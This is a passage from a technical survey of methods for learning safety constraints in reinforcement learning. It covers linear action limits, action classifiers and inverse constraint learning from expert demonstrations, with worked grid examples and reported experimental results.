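$$\bar{c}(s') \approx \bar{c}(s) + g(s) \cdot x.$$

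Suppose a server room is at 24°C and must stay at or below 27°C, and the network estimates that each unit of extra load adds 2°C. The predicted temperature with $x$ units of extra load is then $24 + 2x$, so the limit is $x \le 1.5$.

Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task and trained the network to minimize the squared error of its predictions. This method avoids two of the difficulties in CERES. An all-zero $g$ would predict that the action never affects the signal, which produces an error whenever the action does affect it. Because each signal has its own network, it is also clear which limit a dangerous action should break.

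Dalal and colleagues' method needs a suitable measurement, whereas CERES needs only a record of whether the agent failed. Their method also checks only one step ahead, so for agents with momentum they set the limit slightly short of the real boundary to leave the agent room to avoid crossing it. CERES can learn about failures several steps away without this adjustment if its labels cover enough future steps.

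### What linear limits cannot express

Any set of linear limits allows a convex set of actions, meaning that if two actions are allowed, so is every action between them. For the midpoint of two allowed actions $x$ and $y$, each limit gives

$$g_i \cdot \frac{x+y}{2} = \frac{g_i \cdot x + g_i \cdot y}{2} \le h_i.$$

This means the network cannot represent a simple and common rule, that the agent may pass an obstacle on the left or the right but may not go straight on. Suppose a narrow post is ahead. The agent can safely step left, to (−0.06, 0.08), or right, to (0.06, 0.08), but a step of (0, 0.08) hits the post. The unsafe step is halfway between the safe ones, so a network that allows both safe steps must also allow the unsafe one. Adding more limits does not help, because any limit that removes the unsafe step also removes at least one of the safe ones.

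The loss can be zero despite this problem. All three actions lie on the boundary of the single limit $x_2 \le 0.08$, so each has zero loss, even though the network allows the agent to hit the post. But suppose the unsafe step is slightly shorter, at (0, 0.07), and the interior point is zero, so the network must also allow standing still. The unsafe step then lies inside the triangle formed by standing still and the two safe steps. No set of limits can give zero loss for all three examples, so training has to compromise between allowing the unsafe step and forbidding a safe one.

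The network could instead output a limit that allows a step to only one side. A limit at 45° with an offset of 0.02 allows only the step to the left, while one at 135° allows only the step to the right. Since the limits depend on the state, the allowed side can vary, for instance according to which side the target is on. But a network's outputs usually change smoothly between states, so the angle may pass through 90° between the states where the left step is allowed and those where the right step is. At 90°, the limit forbids all three steps.

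How much this matters depends on the environment. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a set of safe actions is not necessarily convex, but proves that it is convex if the model of the system's motion is linear and the safe states form a zonotope, a type of convex shape with flat faces. Motion in the fixed maze is linear because each step is added to the position. The outer border is a square, so it causes no difficulty on its own. The hole makes the safe floor non-convex, although a single line still describes the safe steps well beside a long straight edge. Difficulty arises at corners that project into the floor and around small obstacles that the agent could pass on either side.

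Using two limits is also restrictive, because two straight boundaries can enclose a wedge or a strip but not a closed shape. They therefore cannot exactly describe a dead end with walls on three sides. A third limit would solve this but would require two more network outputs.

### Classifying individual actions

A plain classifier takes the state and a proposed action and estimates whether the action is safe. It can learn a region of any shape, including one with a gap in the middle, and it needs no interior point or unit vectors. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) describes binary classification as the basic approach to learning a constraint. Pham and colleagues drew inspiration from researchers who had deliberately crashed a drone into objects and trained a classifier to judge whether a direction was safe to fly in.

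With a short list of actions, such as the buttons of an Atari game, the agent can check each one and discard the unsafe ones. A continuous action has infinitely many possible values, so when the classifier rejects one, the agent has to search for a safe replacement. If the limits on actions are linear, this search is a standard problem with a single best answer, which a solver can find reliably.

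Dalal and colleagues first tried a network that took both state and action as inputs. It corrected unsafe actions, but they preferred linear limits because each correction required its own run of gradient descent, a repeated search for small improvements. The search was slow, needed careful tuning, and could stop at an answer that was only locally best. It was also unstable because the network was much more sensitive to some action components than others. If the agent in the post example proposes going straight on, there are also equally good corrections on the left and the right, so a tiny change in the proposal can flip the result from one side to the other.

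Researchers still use this approach. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) describes methods that run gradient descent on a learned model of which actions are feasible, and proposes replacing projection with a learned mapping into the feasible set. Other alternatives to projection assume that the set of permitted actions is convex. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), for example, confines a policy to such a set and also assumes that a computer can calculate the set's centre and boundary. The set is often defined by linear limits.

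Work on language models has since used similar geometry. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) represents a text by the model's internal features, a long list of numbers, and learns linear limits that separate safe from unsafe texts. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) suggests that such flat boundaries may fit poorly if unsafe concepts spread out from a common origin. It defines cone-shaped unsafe regions, each with its own tip, axis and angle, and treats everything outside the cones as safe. When the angle between a cone's axis and its side is 90°, its boundary is flat, which makes it a linear limit.

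A cone could also describe the post. A cone with its tip at (0, 0.02), its axis pointing straight ahead and an angle of 30° would forbid forward steps longer than 0.02 while allowing the agent to pass on either side. A cone is more flexible than a linear limit and simpler than a general classifier, but the allowed set is no longer convex, so a correction could again move the action to either side.

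### Separating the maze examples

In the fixed maze, Pham and colleagues trained a network with two limits on the labelled pairs from the person's trajectories. They used Adam, a standard training algorithm, with equal numbers of positives and negatives in each batch. After every pass through the negatives, they counted how many positives met both limits and how many negatives broke at least one. They report that minimizing the loss separated the two groups correctly, and conclude that the loss is a good substitute for counting errors directly, which would provide no useful gradient for training.

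This result shows that two linear limits can fit the examples, but it is weaker evidence that the network will predict correctly in new states. Pham and colleagues do not describe a separate test set. Their method of labelling also makes the task easier. In a typical visited state, the positive example is the person's next step, and one of the negatives is the reverse of their previous step. If the person was moving in a fairly straight line, these point in nearly opposite directions, so one limit can separate them and the other can rule out steps into a nearby wall.

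Actions labelled both positive and negative because the person turned back are difficult to classify. If the boundary passes exactly through such an action, the loss is zero for both labels, but the network allows the action and so misclassifies the negative. Counting the negatives separately would reveal this error, which does not show up in the loss.

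## Inferring a constraint by comparing safe demonstrations with a learner's behaviour

CERES needs both safe and unsafe examples, but some datasets, such as recordings of careful drivers, contain only safe decisions. Inverse constraint learning infers a constraint from such recordings and the reward the demonstrator was trying to earn.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain the idea with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and the reward favours arriving quickly. The expert takes the longer route over the upper bridge because a lion is sitting on the lower one. An observer who knows the reward but not about the lion can infer from the expert's choice that the lower bridge should be avoided. More generally, if a competent expert passes up an available behaviour with a higher reward, something in that behaviour was probably forbidden.

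This conclusion depends on the assumed reward being correct. If the expert avoids the lower bridge only because it is muddy, and the assumed reward omits this dislike of mud, the method will wrongly infer that the bridge is forbidden. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, note that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward, or both. They therefore take the reward as given, as most work in this area does.

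### One detour, many explanations

In a small example, an agent moves on a grid of three rows and three columns. It starts at the left end of the middle row, and its target is at the right end. It moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and receives a reward of −1 for each step. The direct route through the centre takes two steps. The expert instead goes up, along the top row and down again, which takes four.

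If the expert always takes a shortest permitted route, the centre must be off limits. But the demonstration gives no evidence about the three cells in the bottom row. Each could be safe or unsafe, so eight constraints fit the demonstration, from "avoid the centre" to "avoid everything the expert did not visit". An agent that learns the largest constraint when only the centre is unsafe will not attempt later tasks in the bottom row, while an agent that learns the smallest when the bottom row is full of holes can fall into one.

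*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem that the data provide no basis for choosing between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits. Every method below therefore adds an assumption or more data to narrow the choice.

### Choosing the most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations. They assume that the expert usually takes high-reward routes but not always the best one. Under a constraint $C$, the probability of a permitted route $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ is

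$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted routes. A route that breaks $C$ has probability zero. The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so the only way to make them more probable is to shrink $Z(C)$. The best constraint therefore rules out as many likely routes as possible without ruling out any demonstrated one.

In the small grid, 12 routes reach the target within four steps. One is direct, and the other 11 take four steps, some by doubling back. If only these routes count, the probabilities are as follows.

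| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Probability of the expert's route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5% |
| Bottom middle | 8 | 7% |
| Centre | 2 | 50% |
| Centre and bottom middle | 1 | 100% |
| All four unvisited cells | 1 | 100% |

Forbidding the centre makes the expert's behaviour much less surprising, but also forbidding a harmless bottom cell makes it even less surprising. As Scobee and Sastry acknowledge, if any set of state-action pairs can be a constraint, forbidding everything the expert did not do always scores best.

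To avoid this, they add constraints one at a time, choosing the most useful each time, and stop when the fit improves by less than a threshold. They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted mix of routes matches the demonstrated mix. With one demonstration, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the value in the table's last column. Forbidding the centre reduces it from 2.91 to 0.69, and then forbidding a bottom cell reduces it to 0. With a threshold of 1, the method would stop after forbidding the centre, which is correct if the bottom row is safe. With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry use in their main experiments, it would also forbid a bottom cell.

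More demonstrations help here because a single one along the bottom route removes all three bottom cells from consideration. If the expert has no preference between the top and bottom routes, the chance that ten demonstrations all take the same route is 1 in 512.

Adding constraints one at a time is much faster than trying every combination. The first two constraints chosen this way always rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and larger sets always rule out at least 63% as much as the best set of the same size.

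Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid, where the agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. With 100 demonstrations, it identified constraints on states, on actions and on a feature of certain cells. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right along the bottom would almost never make that move even if it were allowed.

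Demonstrations reveal only the hazards that keep an expert from a higher reward. This matters for exploration because a learner early in training acts partly at random and tries many things no expert would consider, so it can run into hazards that the demonstrations don't reveal.

In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that Scobee and Sastry divided into one-foot squares. They first learned a reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but marked only some of the squares it covered, along with three squares of clear floor. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but could have marked more clear floor too.

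### Replacing the list of cells with a network

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a list of possible constraints and a model of how the environment responds to each action. Anwar and colleagues remove both requirements by training a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for allowed state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. A trajectory's score is the product of the network's outputs for its steps, so one forbidden step is enough to rule it out.

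Two stages alternate. First, a learner trains to maximize the reward while obeying the current network, using PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. Then the network changes in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \big( L_{\text{expert}} - L_{\text{learner}} \big),$$

where $L_{\text{expert}}$ is the average logarithm of the network's scores for the expert's trajectories, and $L_{\text{learner}}$ is the same average for a sample of the learner's. The first term raises the scores of steps the expert took, and the second lowers the scores of steps the learner took. Suppose the network begins by allowing everything. The learner crosses the lower bridge and the expert doesn't, so the score of the lower bridge falls. In the next round the learner has to find another way.

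Anwar and colleagues add a term that rewards scores close to 1, which favours small constraints. But they apply it only to trajectories that the expert or the learner has produced. In parts of the environment that neither has entered, the network's output depends on how it happens to generalize.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The robots earn reward for covering distance, and moving backwards is easier than moving forwards, so the hidden constraint forbids going back beyond $x = -3$. The method matched the expert on both robots, as did their adaptation of the imitation method GAIL to use the known reward. A plain classifier trained to separate expert from learner trajectories did much worse.

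The differences were greater when Anwar and colleagues transferred the ant's constraint to new agents, an ant with two disabled legs and a simple point robot with a different task. Only the constraint from their own method allowed the new agents to perform as well as an expert. The constraints from the two alternatives forbade too much. Under them, the agents never went out of bounds, but they earned even less than an agent that ignored the constraint and had its episodes cut short for violating it. Because the point robot has no legs, the researchers first retrained the constraint for that test on the ant's position alone. This made the constraint easier to learn, because the network no longer had to work out which of the ant's 113 state variables mattered.

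### Limits that experts sometimes exceed

Both methods assume that no demonstration breaks the constraint. If one driver in a hundred cuts across a corner, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can no longer forbid that corner. Some limits apply to an average instead of to each episode, such as Gaurav and colleagues' example of using no more than 3 units of energy on average. If an expert uses 2 units in half of the episodes and 4 in the rest, a method that must permit every demonstration cannot infer an energy limit below 4.

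Gaurav and colleagues instead learn a cumulative constraint, with a cost function $c$ and a budget $\beta$. Writing $J^\pi(c)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, they alternate between two problems. In the first, they find the policy with the highest reward that satisfies $J^\pi(c) \le \beta$ and add it to a collection $\Pi$. In the second, they change the cost function to

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J^{\pi}(c) \quad \text{such that} \quad J^{\pi_E}(c) \le \beta,$$

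where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. This makes even the cheapest policy in the collection as costly as possible while keeping the expert within budget. Multiplying both $c$ and $\beta$ by ten would change nothing, so they fix $\beta$ in advance.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that, if only one policy achieves the expert's reward, the process ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the expert. This is weaker than recovering the constraint. They explain that the proof works because the process eventually rules out every policy except the expert's, and that the resulting cost function may be far too strict for any other task. Their practical algorithm loses the guarantee because it replaces the minimum over $\Pi$ with a weighted average that is easier to optimize, though they report that it still converges in their experiments.

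### Demonstrations of several tasks

A second task removes the ambiguity in the small grid. Suppose the expert also has to get from the bottom left to the bottom right and walks straight along the bottom row. We then know those three cells are safe, so the centre is the only cell left that could be forbidden.

Kim and colleagues build a method on this idea, for tasks that have different rewards but share the same constraint. They treat a single task as a game. One player chooses a policy, while the other chooses a constraint $c$ from a set of candidates $\mathcal{F}$ to make that policy look as unsafe as possible compared with the expert:

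$$\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r) \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_{c \in \mathcal{F}}\; \big[J(\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c)\big] \le 0.$$

Here $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ over an episode under policy $\pi$. The solution is the highest-reward policy that is at least as safe as the expert under every candidate constraint. With $K$ tasks there are $K$ policies but still only one constraint:

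$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{F}}\; \min_{\pi^1, \dots, \pi^K}\; \max_{\lambda^1, \dots, \lambda^K \ge 0}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[J(\pi_E^k, r^k - \lambda^k c) - J(\pi^k, r^k - \lambda^k c)\big].$$

Each $\lambda^k$ is the constraint's weight in task $k$. A constraint that forbids the bottom row scores badly because it penalizes the expert in the second task.

Kim and colleagues prove three results, each under its own conditions. The first concerns a single task. It assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates and that each round of training finds the best policy exactly, and it ignores errors from having only a limited number of demonstrations. Under these conditions, at least one of the constraints found during training leads to a policy that earns at least the expert's reward and exceeds the expert's true cost by no more than $\bar\epsilon T$ in an episode of $T$ steps. Here $\bar\epsilon$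 measures how much worse the chosen constraints were, on average, than the best single choice in hindsight, and it shrinks with more rounds of training.

The second result gives very demanding conditions for recovering the constraint exactly. There must be as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and no policy may be a mixture of the others. Each expert must be optimal for its task and able to get more reward if the constraint did not exist. The nine-cell grid with four actions would require 36 experts.

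Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as an unnecessary goal, because a constraint only has to be right in places where the agent has a reason to go. Their third result therefore settles for good performance on average over new tasks. The training tasks must be random draws from the same source as the new ones. The experts must be safe on average, and for every candidate constraint some policy must be able to satisfy it. The required number of tasks is then proportional to

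$$\log\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}\right) \frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidates, $\delta$ the chance that the result fails and $\epsilon$ the acceptable error in estimating the cost. With episodes of 100 steps and an acceptable error of 1 unit of cost per episode, the fraction on the right is already 40,000.

Their experiment needed far fewer tasks. In ten tasks, a simulated ant had to cross a maze to reach different cells in the rightmost column. The walls did not stop the ant, but each step it spent passing through one had a cost that the learner could not observe. A network trained on one task produced nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze, and the resulting policies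 matched the experts in reward and safety. The same ten tasks had supplied the training data, so the experiment did not directly test new tasks.

### Experts with different preferences

Kim and colleagues know the reward for each task, but in a collection of recorded car journeys, nobody may know which drivers wanted to arrive quickly and which wanted a pleasant view. A method that assumes everyone was in a hurry would treat a scenic detour as evidence of a closed road.

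Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, extend Scobee and Sastry's approach to unlabelled demonstrations from several types of expert. Each type $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the population and has its own preferences $w_k$, but all types obey the same constraint. The probability of a permitted route is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \frac{e^{R_{w_k}(\xi)}}{Z(C, w_k)},$$

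where $R_{w_k}(\xi)$ is the route's reward according to type $k$. The algorithm estimates which type probably produced each route, updates each type's preferences to fit its routes, and then adds unvisited cells to the shared constraint if this makes the routes sufficiently more probable. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

Their test used ten routes from an expert who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks. Neither expert could enter water. The algorithm recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked several ordinary cells that neither expert had visited, the same ambiguity as before. On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for Scobee and Sastry's approach and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' approach. If each cell is either allowed or forbidden, 0.027 corresponds to less than one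 wrong cell out of 25, and 0.25 to about six.

However, another experiment suggests that modelling two types of expert is not the main reason for this improvement. Over 50 repetitions with mixed demonstrations, the two-type version of the algorithm had an error of 0.023 and the one-type version 0.027. Most of the gain may come from learning the reward from the demonstrations, which the one-type version also does but the two older methods do not. Users must also specify the number of types in advance.

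### When the expert and the learner visit the same places

A learner that breaks the constraint still spends most of its time in safe places, many of which the expert also visits. The update rule of Anwar and colleagues both raises and lowers the scores of these shared places. Suppose the expert passes through a doorway once per trajectory, while the learner occupies it three times. The first term raises the doorway's score in proportion to the expert's one visit, and the second lowers it in proportion to the learner's three. The score falls, even though the expert has shown the doorway to be safe.

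In theory this corrects itself, because a learner that retrains fully after each update will start to avoid the doorway, and the expert's visits will then raise the score again. But full retraining is slow, so in practice the learner trains only briefly between updates. Gaurav and colleagues found that the same conflict slows their method. To counter this, they train a model to recognize expert-like behaviour and give less weight to learner trajectories that resemble it.

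In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), Baiyu Peng and Aude Billard treat the conflict as a labelling problem. The expert's states are known to be safe, whereas the learner's are an unlabelled mixture of safe and unsafe states. They therefore use positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning for this kind of data. They also discard any learner trajectory that earns less reward than the expert's, since it gives no reason to suspect a violation.

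Their first method trains a classifier to tell the expert's states from the learner's, then corrects its output. Let $f$ be the fraction of safe states in the data that come from demonstrations. If that fraction is the same everywhere in the safe region, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe} \mid s) = \frac{\Pr(\text{demonstrated} \mid s)}{f}.$$

So the classifier should treat a state as safe when its output exceeds $0.5f$, rather than 0.5. Suppose the doorway accounts for 5% of the expert's steps and 10% of the learner's, and the classifier gives equal weight to the two sets. Its output for the doorway will be about $0.05/(0.05+0.10) = 0.33$. With the usual threshold, the classifier would label the doorway unsafe, but if $f$ is 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.2 and the classifier labels it safe.

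This correction assumes that the expert and the learner distribute their time similarly across the safe region. If the expert always takes the top row and the learner takes the bottom one, the assumption fails and the method forbids the bottom row. In a second paper, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), Peng and Billard call the assumption potentially unrealistic and replace it with a rule based on distance.

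Under the new rule, a learner's state counts as unsafe only if its average distance to the $k$ nearest demonstrated states exceeds a threshold $d_r$. A classifier then trains on these states as negatives and the demonstrations as positives. Training leaves out most of the learner's other states, so the doorway no longer receives contradictory labels. The method also keeps unsafe examples from earlier rounds.

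The ambiguity remains because the user must choose $d_r$. A value of zero forbids nearly every state that the learner visits but the expert does not, while a large value forbids only states far from any demonstration. Peng and Billard describe this threshold as the user's belief about the size of the unsafe region, and accept that some such choice is unavoidable.

They compared this method with Anwar and colleagues' method on a simulated robot arm whose demonstrator had kept to lower speeds than the arm allowed. Policies trained on the speed limit inferred from 30 demonstrations broke the true limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the older method. The results varied a lot between the eight runs, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 19.2 percentage points.

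In another task, the arm had to avoid tall cylinders. The inferred constraint covered 94% of the unsafe region, and the resulting policy entered that region on only 0.5% of steps. But only 48% of what the constraint forbade was unsafe, which would be a problem if a later task required the arm to move through the safe part of the forbidden region.

### Putting safety into the value estimates

Another method discourages the learner from entering unfamiliar states instead of modelling the constraint. SafeQIL, the algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), does this by changing the learner's Q-values, which are its estimates of future reward.

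A classifier $\phi(s)$ estimates the probability that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones. The learner then receives a blend of the task reward $r$ and a penalty for unfamiliarity:

$$R(s,a) = \phi(s)\, r(s,a) + (1 - \phi(s)) \log \phi(s).$$

If $\phi$ is 0.1 and the task reward is 1, the learner receives about $-1.97$. SafeQIL also discourages the Q-value in an unfamiliar state from exceeding an estimate taken from a similar demonstrated state, which keeps the learner from predicting a large reward where it has no evidence of safety. Because the blend applies to each step separately, a learner that strays can still gain by returning to familiar states. In the method of Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, one bad step rules out the whole trajectory.

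Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 violation-free human demonstrations, steered by keyboard, for each of four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robots and hazards. They compared SafeQIL with several methods, including SAC, the standard off-policy algorithm that SafeQIL builds on, and VICRL, which is related to Anwar and colleagues' earlier method but infers a probability distribution over constraints. The results are averages over three training runs, with the reward first and the safety cost second.

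| Task | Human | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30% to 93% lower than SAC's, but never close to the demonstrations' zero cost. SafeQIL matched the human's reward only in the circle task, where VICRL earned about the same reward and was safer. In the last two tasks, SafeQIL's reward was negative. VICRL's cost was lower or about the same in those tasks, but its reward was much worse.

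The classifier may explain part of the lost reward. It is trained to separate the learner's states from the expert's, so its output would move towards 0.5 if the learner behaved just like the expert. A learner behaving perfectly would then receive only half of the task reward, minus a penalty of about 0.35 per step. The evidence for the cap on Q-values is weak. Without the cap, the average cost in the goal task was slightly lower, at 29 instead of 34, though it varied more between the three runs.

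### The learner has to break the constraint

All of these methods infer danger from the difference between what the expert did and what a reward-seeking learner would do. In the update rule of Anwar and colleagues, for example, only the learner's own visits can lower the network's scores. If the learner never crosses the lower bridge, nothing in the data marks it as forbidden. The learner therefore usually has to break the unknown constraint before these methods can infer it.

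Scobee and Sastry avoid this by calculating the learner's likely routes from a model of the environment, which is practical only when there are few states. Most of the other methods run the learner in a simulator. The simulator does not need to contain the hazard. In the cartoon, for example, it has no lion, so the learner can cross the lower bridge unharmed. This is an advantage over CERES, which can label an action unsafe only if the simulator registers a failure. Inverse constraint learning can infer rules that no simulator contains, such as a person's wish that a robot arm move slowly near glass.

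On real equipment, the first learner would have to cross the real bridge. It can also be hard to build a simulator that is accurate except for leaving out the hazard. Anwar and colleagues give industrial plant controllers as an example, and suggest learning constraints from recorded data alone, so that no learner has to behave unsafely. Where a simulator exists, the learner can violate the constraint there instead of on real equipment, and later agents can start with the inferred constraint.

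## Inferring a constraint without collecting unsafe behaviour

If researchers know the reward and how the environment responds to each action, a program can calculate routes that would have earned more reward than the expert's, such as crossing the lower bridge, without any agent having to take them. Such a route probably breaks the unknown constraint, so it can serve as an unsafe example.

### Cheaper routes than the expert's

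Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They describe each task by a cost to minimize instead of a reward to maximize. The algorithm needs the cost function, the dynamics (the rule for how each action changes the state) and safe demonstrations that are optimal or nearly so. It searches for trajectories that start and finish where a demonstration did, obey the dynamics and have a lower cost than that demonstration.

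In the three-by-three grid described earlier, the expert took four steps around the centre. The only shorter route is two steps through the centre, and both its ends are safe, so the centre must be unsafe. Routes along the bottom row are no shorter than the expert's, so the algorithm cannot infer whether that row is safe.

If the grid had a fourth column, the direct route would pass through two unvisited cells. It would still be shorter than the detour and so still unsafe, but the hazard could be in either cell or both. The unsafe label therefore applies to the whole trajectory, not to any particular step. On long routes, the label provides very little information. Knowing that a shorter route through ten unvisited cells is unsafe rules out only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of safe and unsafe cells, the one in which all ten are safe.

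Chou and colleagues learn more from each route by keeping most of the demonstration fixed and changing a short piece of it. If only one state differs from the demonstration, that state must be unsafe, which can halve the number of possible constraints. The cost has to add up over steps, or behave similarly, so that lowering the cost of one piece always lowers the cost of the whole route.

In a continuous space, infinitely many trajectories have lower objective values, so the algorithm samples from this set using hit-and-run, which treats each trajectory as a single point in a high-dimensional space. From a point inside the set, it picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set, and repeats.

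The algorithm then divides the space into cells and gives each cell $z$ a value $O(z)$ of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The values must satisfy

$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \in \text{cheaper route}} O(z) \ge 1$$

for every demonstration and every cheaper route. Many maps may satisfy these conditions. To find out whether a cell is certainly unsafe, the algorithm sets it to safe and asks a solver for a consistent map. If there is none, the cell must be unsafe.

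In a test on a five-by-five grid, four demonstrations left eight cells unvisited, so 256 constraints were consistent with them. Adding the higher-reward routes reduced the number to three. No further demonstration could distinguish between these three, because no task in that grid has a higher-reward route through only one of the two uncertain cells.

Chou and colleagues also prove that, if the agent moves at most $\Delta x$ per step, their method can prove a state unsafe only if the state lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe region. The method can single out one state as unsafe only if every other state on the route is safe, so the route must enter the region and leave it in consecutive steps. An agent with the same step size must land in this outer shell before it can go deeper, so knowing the whole shell would be enough to keep it out. But the method usually finds only part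 of the shell. For example, when the cost is path length, it cannot prove any state unsafe beside a long straight edge, because no shorter route enters the obstacle there for a single step.

People rarely take exactly the lowest-cost route, so a route that costs slightly less than a demonstration may also be safe. If a demonstration may cost up to 10% more than the best safe route, the cautious solution is to divide its cost by 1.1 and treat only routes below that as unsafe, but this can leave little to learn from. For human driving in a simulator, Chou and colleagues instead assigned each lower-cost route a probability of being unsafe. The probability was 1 for routes costing less than 90% of the demonstration's cost, and fell steadily to zero as the cost approached the demonstration's.

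### Using records that already contain mistakes

This calculation needs a model of the robot's dynamics, which nobody can write down for many robots. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) uses recorded data instead. Its algorithm, ICSDICE, works from a fixed dataset of expert trajectories and trajectories from policies that may have broken the constraint, with no further interaction with the environment.

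The reasoning resembles that of Chou and colleagues but applies to policies instead of single routes. A policy's distribution is the proportion in which it visits each state-action pair. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which shares an author with the ICSDICE paper, defines a superior distribution as one that earns more reward than the expert's. Each superior distribution must include at least one forbidden pair, so a constraint can explain the expert's behaviour by assigning a cost to some pair in it that the expert never visited.

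To find distributions with high reward, ICSDICE maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r(s,a)] - \beta\, D(\rho \,\Vert\, \rho^{O}),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution, $\rho^{O}$ the distribution of the recorded data, $D$ a measure of the difference between them and $\beta$ a weight. The second term keeps the estimate close to behaviour that somebody has recorded. If no recorded trajectory crosses the lower bridge, ICSDICE has little evidence about what crossing it would earn.

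The dataset therefore needs to contain some unsafe behaviour. This is a serious obstacle for a new robot, because someone would have to run unsafe policies to collect the data, but not for, say, a hospital or a car fleet that already has years of records of mixed quality. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adds that the results are unstable and depend heavily on the settings, the choice of $D$, and the proportions of expert, unsafe, and safe but mediocre trajectories in the dataset.

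### Finding a limit from the expert's optimality

In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) return to calculating unsafe examples, but they learn the dynamics from the safe demonstrations. They also use how close the expert came to the limit as a second source of evidence.

Suppose the reward is simply the agent's speed $v$, the constraint is $v \le \theta$ with $\theta$ unknown, and the expert drives at 0.5. The expert's safety shows only that $\theta$ is at least 0.5. But going faster would earn more, so an optimal driver would hold back at 0.5 only if that were the limit, and $\theta$ must be exactly 0.5. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for the best solution of a constrained problem, generalize this argument. For a single decision with constraint $c \le 0$, they require

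$$\nabla r = \lambda \nabla c, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda c = 0.$$

Under the first condition, the constraint must exactly balance the pull of the reward. Under the last, it can do so only where the expert is right at the limit, with $c = 0$. In the example, both slopes are 1, so $\lambda$ is 1 and $c$ must be 0. For a whole trajectory, extra terms account for the effect of each action on later states.

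Chou and colleagues had already used these conditions in a 2020 paper to infer constraints with a known formula but unknown parameters, such as a sphere of unknown radius. They assumed known dynamics, whereas Zhang and colleagues repeat the calculation with learned dynamics and one expert trajectory per task. Zhang and colleagues recover a limit of −2.98 for the half-cheetah, whose true limit is again $x = -3$, and a radius of 0.22 for a simulated swimmer avoiding an obstacle of radius 0.2. For an ant with the same true limit as the half-cheetah, they get −2.05, which forbids almost a unit of safe ground. They link this error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well. Given the same formula, ICSDICE estimates the limit at −1.23 for the half-cheetah and −3.99 for the ant, so it would let the ant go about a unit too far.

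### Counterfactual KKT

When the constraint's formula is unknown, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network $\hat c(s,a)$ whose output is positive for forbidden state-action pairs. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, uses a loss with two parts.

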